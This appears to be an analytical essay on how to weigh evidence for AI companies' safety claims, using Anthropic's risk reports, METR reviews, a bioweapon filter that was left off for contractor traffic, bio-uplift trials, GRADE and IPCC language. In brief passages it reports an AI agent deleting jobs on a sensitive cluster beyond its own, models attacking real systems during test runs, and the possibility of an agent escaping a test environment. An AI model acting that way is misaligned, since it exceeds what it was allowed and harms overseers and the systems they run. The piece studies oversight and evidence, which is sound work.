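(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 such trials the bound is 3/300, so the company can't exclude a failure rate of about 1%. A safeguard with that failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. At a 1% failure rate, a million harmful requests would produce about 10,000 failures. The company would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

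Even this bound is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers catch every failure. If the 300 requests are ten requests, each reworded 30 times, the safeguard may have faced only ten independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 26%. If the testers miss one failure in five, the bound for 300 independent trials rises from 1% to 1.25%. The formula also can't account for an attacker who invents a method that nobody tested.

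The absence of reported incidents in real use is also stronger evidence when monitoring was more likely to catch them. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that serious misuse has happened. If monitoring had a 90% chance of catching it, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to about 1%. If monitoring had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

Anthropic monitors only part of its own staff's AI traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the company's report for people in cybersecurity, highlights a case where an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No automated monitoring covered the agent, and the company learned of the deletions from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

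Published cases of misuse have a related limit, because they show that people attempt misuse and that the company catches some attempts, but not how many it misses. For example, Anthropic says it has blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

A count of incidents can be hard to interpret when it is unclear how many test runs could have produced one. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Mowshowitz describes 141,006 as the number of times a model had unintended access to the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes it in a letter to Anthropic as the number of runs reviewed, and asks which models and periods those runs covered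 and whether the three incidents are the only ones. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, but if only 1,000 of those runs had given a model the opportunity to attack a real system, the rate would be about one in 333.

### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

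METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available in the staff survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If sixteen people had each put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and the published result would have looked the same. Staff were also told in the survey that it was a main input on whether to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

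Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic didn't question anyone who had given a low answer, so the follow-up could only lower the result. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

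METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence, because many people were using the model and some of them would have been keen to announce such a result. METR grades the rigour of an argument separately from whether it agrees with the conclusion, and here it agreed with the conclusion but thought the published evidence couldn't establish it.

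The February report's wording is also uneven. In the summary, Anthropic calls the model "far from being able to fully automate" the work, but the passage METR reviewed makes the weaker claim that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. Someone who read only the summary would have been more reassured than the company's own analysis justified.

By August, Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this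 factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning.

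For the review, METR's staff had far more access than outsiders usually get. They worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, though they didn't try the unreleased models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

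METR's main public measurement combines many benchmark scores into one index. Using it, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

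The strength of a finding also depends on its baseline. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a speedup factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

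So the published numbers aren't enough to show whether progress has doubled. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the data. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

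Later reports of the result left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

The assessment also includes a result from informal polls that is even easier to misuse. On average, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it is true, overall progress may not be 12 times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better methods. In that model, researchers would have to work perhaps ten times faster to keep overall progress at double its old pace.

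### The filters that missed eleven months of traffic

In its February risk report, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests in real time among its current protections. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". At the time, its biological-weapons filters were not running on any of the conversations in which outside contractors tested its models and rated their answers.

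From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the bioweapon filters for contractors, along with the system that logged flagged conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access during this period, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without checks strict enough to stop even a low-level threat. Because the logging was off, the absence of alerts was no evidence that they were behaving well.

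The February description was accurate for Anthropic's ordinary customers, but the company had not considered that the risk could arise on its contractor platforms. A finding that a safeguard exists is therefore incomplete unless it also includes who and what the safeguard applies to, and when someone last checked that it was running.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model search the human side of the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read a random 30 of those 378 and all of the other 62. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

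By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a clean sample of 30 is consistent with up to about 35 bad transcripts among the 378. This is a weakness because Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and a role in those exercises would have given them enough cover. The company read only a small sample from the group where misuse would have been easiest to hide. A bigger unknown is how many harmful conversations the searching model failed to flag. Anthropic argues that most conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. That argument is reasonable, but it is about what misuse would look like and doesn't measure how much there was.

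Anthropic now says that the risk in February was "low", not "very low". It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is probably the more important admission. If one safeguard can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, readers should have less confidence in the company's descriptions of its other safeguards, even those with no known faults.

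### Standards for showing the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Developers often publish the questions behind an ordinary benchmark score, but may give no traceable method for concluding that a model poses low risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require better evidence for five types of claim. The examples in the table are shortened from theirs.

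| Type of claim | Example | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the raters' instructions and the reason for the pass mark |
| Better alignment | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | The testing setup and the system that scored answers in training |
| Expert attack summary | Outside experts found no added weapons risk above the threshold | The method and the reason for the threshold |
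| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

Several of these examples are bare percentages. Under the proposal, a percentage counts as a safety claim only if the paper uses it to argue that a model is safe enough, has stayed below a threshold or has adequate protections. This distinction is sensible because a refusal rate of 94% is a finding, and judging whether it is good enough needs a separate argument.

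Authors would have to list every such claim, with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. If the evidence is safe to publish, they would release enough for others to rerun the test. If it is too dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would inspect it, and the claim would count as strong but qualified. If nobody outside can see the evidence, the authors could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to show that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. Under these rules, METR's estimate for Anthropic would probably count as strong but qualified. The same estimate from Anthropic alone, based on evidence no outsider had seen, couldn't support a conclusion about the threshold.

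NeurIPS can only set rules for papers submitted to it, so its rules don't apply to the system cards that companies publish on their own websites. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is aimed at those documents. It sets out what developers should disclose about their tests, starting with chemical and biological ones, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were.

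Fuller reporting would have exposed the weak answer options in Anthropic's staff survey straight away, but not the filter gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it. To find a fault like that, a company has to test each route into its models regularly, for instance by sending harmless dummy requests that the filters should block.

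## Can GRADE, medicine's evidence scale, be used on company claims?

People in medicine have long had to judge evidence from companies that test their own products. Their most widely used tool for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). GRADE works fairly well for trials of whether access to a model helps people with biology, but badly for most other kinds of evidence from AI companies.

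### How a grader reaches a rating

A grader first turns a vague question into one that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). "Is this drug any good?" might become "In adults with high blood pressure, does this drug prevent more strokes over five years than the usual drug?" The grader rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trial may have measured blood pressure well and strokes badly.

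The grader also chooses a threshold, usually the smallest effect that patients would care about, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the minimal important difference. Certainty of evidence is how sure the grader is that the true effect lies on one side of the threshold.

In GRADE, the starting level of certainty depends on the type of study. Evidence from a randomised trial starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Evidence from an observational study starts at low because patients or doctors choose the treatment, and the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with.

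The grader then considers five reasons to lower the rating. Each can lower it by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, graders can claim to have used the method only if they explicitly considered all five.

| Reason to rate down | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The researchers ran the study in a way that could distort the result |
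| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The people, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The study had too few people or events to exclude effects that would change the decision |
| Publication bias | Researchers or companies have probably kept unwelcome results to themselves |

A grader can also raise the rating of a good observational study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering one extra level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Another reason to raise the rating is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. Full GRADE, unlike this simplified version, also counts confounding that would work against the result. If a hospital takes sicker patients than its neighbours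 and still has fewer deaths, its treatment is probably even better than it looks.

The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. High means the grader is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low means the true effect is probably quite different. Reviewers often match their wording to the rating, as *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* does. They write that a treatment "increases" an outcome at high certainty, "probably increases" it at moderate and "may increase" it at low. At very low certainty, they say it is uncertain whether the treatment increases the outcome.

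### Strong decisions on weak evidence

GRADE's most useful idea for AI is to rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences of an option clearly outweigh the bad ones. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a strong recommendation normally requires high or moderate certainty. *GRADE guidelines 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes five exceptions.

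| Situation | Medical example |
|---|---|
| A treatment may save someone whose life is in danger | Giving vitamin K to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is not | Advising healthy people against whole-body scans for cancer |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer | Clearing a stomach infection before trying harsher treatment for an early lymphoma |
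| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Avoiding certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy |
| The benefit is modest, and the harm may be catastrophic | Withholding testosterone from men at risk of prostate cancer |

According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a panel can make such recommendations when it would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

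AI companies often have to weigh a modest benefit against a possible catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone seeking a biological weapon, so it released the model with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That firm decision was sensible even though the evidence was uncertain. A safeguard that costs $10 million and halves a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster would prevent $50 million in losses on average. It would be worth buying whether the true chance was 0.1% or 1%, so the company can decide without knowing which.

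None of this supports releasing a possibly catastrophic model on weak evidence of safety. A company might cite the rule for emergencies on the grounds that AI will cure fatal diseases, but it would be imposing the risk of its model on everybody. The patient bleeding inside the skull bears the risk of the treatment and would probably die without it.

### Do graders agree, and are they right?

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two raters was about 0.3 for first impressions. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the members. This is a large improvement, though the raters had already looked at the evidence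 before they applied GRADE, and the group was testing its own method.

Other researchers got worse results. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, tried GRADE on two reviews containing 48 and 125 studies and found poor to moderate agreement between reviewers. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, which tested a closely related method, found that experienced reviewers could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement was worst when reviewers couldn't combine the studies into one statistical estimate and had to rely on their own judgement, as they nearly always would with evidence about AI models.

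Raters can also agree on a grade and be wrong. If the grades are informative, later research should overturn highly rated results less often than others. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in 2015, using an American version of GRADE. They had professional reviewers grade 160 sets of evidence of varying strength on questions that larger bodies of research had since answered. Results with high grades held up less often than expected, and those with low grades held up more often. Given one result that held up and one that didn't, choosing by grade would have identified the one that held up only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

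The study tested a variant of GRADE, so it doesn't condemn GRADE, but it is a good reason not to treat a grade as a forecast. GRADE's defenders usually reply that the method makes judgements visible so that others can dispute them, and was never meant to remove judgement. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* goes further, telling users that if their intuitive rating is lower than the GRADE rating, the GRADE rating must be wrong, because ratings should reflect "educated, thoughtful gestalts". This makes GRADE more useful for explaining a judgement than for correcting it.

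Guyatt's team concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that, after 20 years and many papers, the official guidance had become out of date and poorly organised. One reader replied in a letter, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, that people often use GRADE "to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies". An AI company that graded its own evidence would also be tempted to use the grades to make flawed evidence look credible.

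### The trials of AI help with biology

Several groups have tested whether AI gives people "uplift", meaning help beyond what they could get without it. Anthropic's 2025 trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable.

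Zhang's team ran its own study on 57 novices, who worked on biology problems at a computer with or without AI models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeated the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI. The two figures can differ much more. If the novices had scored 50% without AI, the same odds ratio would mean a score of 81% with it, only 1.6 times as high.

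*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them in biology. Experts scored the participants' written plans without knowing who had used the model. Before Amazon added safeguards, the model gave material uplift in the radiological scenario but not in biology.

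Amazon's rule made uplift hard to find. A measure counted only if it improved by at least 10% of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Both conditions had to hold in two comparisons, one with people writing plans from scratch and one with people revising existing plans. If each comparison had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 36% of the time. The study had many measures, and so more than one chance to find uplift, but under a rule like this "material uplift" is a stronger finding than "no material uplift".

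In the most recent trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten participants wrote a plan using Reflection's Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection says the study is not statistically significant. With ten people in each group and a yes-or-no outcome, even a difference of five successes to one would not be significant.

Reflection's comparison is suited to asking whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models people can already use, but not to asking whether AI helps novices, because two models could tie whether both are useless or both are very helpful. The same trial can therefore be direct evidence for one claim and indirect evidence for another.

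### Grading the largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas all of those studies tested what people could write or work out. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

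Suppose a company cites this trial for two claims. The narrower claim is that mid-2025 models did not double the share of novices who could complete these tasks. The other, the one the public cares about, is that today's models do not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Both start at high certainty because the trial was randomised.

**Risk of bias.** The team registered its plan in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI. Participants did know, which was unavoidable. Thirteen participants with AI and 12 without dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the team counted them as failures unless they had succeeded. The team lowered one of the standards for success after the study ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which. None of this justifies a lower rating.

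**Inconsistency.** One trial can't disagree with itself. The other studies got different results, but they measured different things.

**Imprecision.** Lowering the rating two levels for imprecision is reasonable. Only nine people succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so it includes a doubling. Hong's team calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate it observed, a standard formula gives about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

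A different threshold would change the rating. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is well outside the completed trial's interval, so there is little reason to rate down a claim that mid-2025 models gave less than a fivefold uplift. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore support a company's claim with high or low certainty, depending on the size of effect the company says it has ruled out.

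**Indirectness** hardly affects the narrow claim but seriously weakens the broad one, because the models are old. In August 2026, Anthropic said its own tests had found that a newer model, Fable 5, could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift" (The Next Web, *Access versus catastrophe*). *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) discusses a close parallel in medicine, the use of antibody drugs for Covid. Trials had shown that the drugs saved lives, but the virus changed and laboratory tests suggested the drugs no longer worked well. A WHO panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

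The outcome is also a surrogate, a stand-in for what matters. Guyatt's team advises rating down two levels when a surrogate only loosely predicts the real outcome. The tasks could be easier than a real attack, because Hong's participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and never had to join the steps into one project. The trial may also have been too hard in other ways, since participants could use AI only during four-hour sessions and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

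Some critics also object to studying novices at all. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. This objection is good if a company cites the trial to show that its models are safe in general, but not if the company's claim is only about novices.

There is little sign of **publication bias** in this one trial, because the team registered the study and published a result that surprised many experts.

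| | Mid-2025 models did not double success on these tasks | Today's models do not materially help novices make a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | Can't judge from one trial | Can't judge from one trial |
| Imprecision | Down two | Down two |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
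| **Certainty** | **Low** | **Very low** |

Another grader might take off one level for imprecision and rate the narrow claim moderate. The broad claim would still be rated very low. Even a trial with thousands of participants could not raise its rating above low if the trial used the same tasks and models.

### Which trials never appear?

Publication bias can affect published trials as a group even when a single trial is free of it. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only about half of all 74 positive.

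Trials of AI uplift have some of the same warning signs. Core GRADE users should be suspicious when the available studies are all small and companies ran most of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. The other six may have run none, or may have run some without reporting them.

Publication bias could also run in the opposite direction from medicine. A drug company wants to show an effect, while an AI company usually wants to show that its model has none. Suppose ten companies test equally helpful models in small trials and, by chance, four of them see no benefit. If only those four publish, every published trial will be reassuring. A company may also have a legitimate reason to withhold an alarming result, because the details could help an attacker. Anthropic's reported uplift is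 more believable because it went against the company's interest in releasing the model quickly.

Hong's trial isn't completely free of this worry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, though, and the team had registered the trial, so outsiders could have noticed if the results never came out, unlike with a test a company runs privately before a release.

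### Where GRADE breaks down

Unlike AI models, drugs stay the same for decades. Four leading models came out while Hong's trial was running, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By the time a careful trial is published, it is indirect evidence about the models people are using. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes how researchers have adapted GRADE for a similar problem, judging treatments for people from experiments on animals. But a mouse trial from 2015 is as good a guide to humans now as it was then, whereas a trial of a 2025 model becomes less relevant with each release.

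As a result, almost everything is rated at the bottom of the scale. For the claim about today's models and real weapons, Hong's eight-week laboratory trial gets "very low", and so would a 20-person writing exercise. The trial is much better evidence, but GRADE has no level below "very low" for the exercise.

GRADE is also meant for a body of evidence. Graders can't assess inconsistency without several studies of the same question, and the standard statistical tests for missing studies require at least ten studies. The uplift trials differ too much in their models, tasks and comparisons to be combined sensibly. Most claims in a risk report rest on even less evidence, often a single set of tests the company ran on its own model.

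A single successful attack shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, but GRADE would normally rate a lone report with no comparison group as very low. GRADE is designed for estimates of how large an effect is, not for claims that something can happen.

GRADE is least suited to claims that something is absent. Anthropic's judgement that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" involves no treatment, no comparison group and no outcome that anyone has counted. A grader could still rate the evidence for it "very low", but the rating would only reflect that the claim isn't about a treatment effect.

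One useful exception is for harms that couldn't occur without the intervention. Guyatt and colleagues accept a study with no comparison group as high-certainty evidence of how often colonoscopy perforates the bowel (0.85 times per 1,000), because people who haven't had a colonoscopy almost never have a perforation in a given month. Similarly, an AI agent can't break out of a test environment unless someone is running it. A company that logged every run and checked all the logs could provide high-certainty evidence of how often its agent escapes, at least for the agent and conditions it tested.

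## Can the IPCC's calibrated language be used on company claims?

Climate scientists can't run randomised trials on the planet, so they need a way to state uncertainty without them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Company risk reports would be clearer if they also separated the two. But the IPCC's likelihood words are too coarse to describe how likely a catastrophe is, and under the panel's rules a company couldn't use them for some of its most important claims.

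### The two scales

The rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC used them again for its sixth assessment.

An IPCC author team reaches a confidence level in two steps. It first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The evidence rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. The team then picks one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula connects the two steps, though more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. A confidence level isn't a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't correspond to a percentage.

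Likelihood words do stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. If they have enough information, they should preferably give numbers instead of the words.

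A single statement can use both scales. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, cites the IPCC's judgment, made with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. A likelihood given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

What a team may print depends on how much it knows:

| What the authors know | What they may report |
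|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood, or nobody can measure it | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of an effect, or its rough size | A confidence level, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event, or a full probability distribution | The probability, which should have high or very high confidence |

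Authors don't always follow the last row strictly, as the medium confidence in the example about 1983–2012 shows.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise teams on how to choose a term. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and people tend to stay too close to the estimates in earlier reports. One remedy is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion. The team should then publish a "traceable account" of the evidence it used and how it weighed it.

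### How readers understand the words

In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published a test of how people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understand the IPCC's probability terms. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, more than 10,000 people took part. They read sentences such as one saying that heatwaves and heavy rain will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability they thought was intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean more than 90%, but according to Fordham University, most people took it to mean around 70%.

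People generally read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% understood the words as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when the text also gave the numbers. For the most extreme words, adding the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings. That is a big improvement for such an easy change, though most people still got the range wrong.

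Safety claims mostly use words for low probabilities, so the public would probably think the risk is higher than the company meant. A company therefore has a selfish reason to publish its numbers, but numbers are also easier to criticise than words.

Readers may also mix up the likelihood and confidence scales. In a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK, some of the IPCC's wording made scientists seem "divided", according to *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025). Scientists can agree completely that an event has a 5% chance, so a reader who takes the likelihood word as a sign of disagreement misjudges the level of confidence.

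### Should low confidence change a decision?

Bradley and colleagues treat confidence as a judgement about a probability (a second-order judgement). Suppose every expert in one group puts a coin's chance of heads at 50%, while another group splits evenly between 0% and 100%. Both groups average 50%, but the first group's answer deserves more confidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether confidence should affect decisions separately from probability. In standard decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a single probability and picks the option with the best expected result, so confidence has no separate role. John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, defends this approach for climate policy and tells people without firm probabilities to "do your best". Someone who follows Broome can still treat low confidence as a reason to gather more evidence, but if the decision can't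 wait, confidence shouldn't affect it.

Bradley and colleagues prefer a model of Hill's in which higher stakes require higher confidence, which comes at the expense of precision. A forecaster might put the chance of rain at 40–60%, be more confident that it is between 30% and 70%, and be even more confident that it is between 10% and 90%. The narrowest range is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Someone with much more to lose should use a wider range, and might then choose the option whose worst expected result across that range is least bad.

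The choice of range could decide whether a company releases a model. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, so the release is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The company has medium confidence that the chance is between 0.1% and 0.5%, but high confidence only that it is between 0.01% and 3%. The company should go ahead if it uses the first range, which is entirely below 1%, but a cautious company using the second should wait because that range extends above 1%.

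Hill's model doesn't specify how much confidence a given decision needs, so a company that wanted to release its AI system could decide that medium confidence was enough. But the company would have to say so, and outsiders could then object to that specific choice.

*Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) proposed clarifying how the IPCC's two scales relate. A critique, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC couldn't apply the proposed model coherently and might mislead people by trying. A reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025), presents the proposal as an incremental clarification of language the IPCC already uses.

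Whoever is right about the IPCC, the trade-off between likelihood and confidence would cause problems in company claims. "Very unlikely, with medium confidence" and "unlikely, with high confidence" can describe the same state of knowledge, so a company could publish whichever sounded better. The simplest protection would be to ask companies for both statements.

The meaning of the likelihoods is also disputed. Some statisticians treat probabilities as long-run frequencies and others as degrees of belief. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods using both approaches, so neither interpretation fits all of them. Dethier concludes that a likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, as scored by some method. On that view, readers learn little from a likelihood word unless the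 author also names the method. Anthropic mostly chooses its likelihood words by using its own judgement to weigh many kinds of evidence, and has no single method to name.

### What "unlikely" means in Anthropic's risk report

In the misalignment section of its August report, Anthropic uses at least six different expressions for likelihood or risk in its headings.

| Anthropic's words | What they describe | Meaning on the IPCC's scale |
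|---|---|---|
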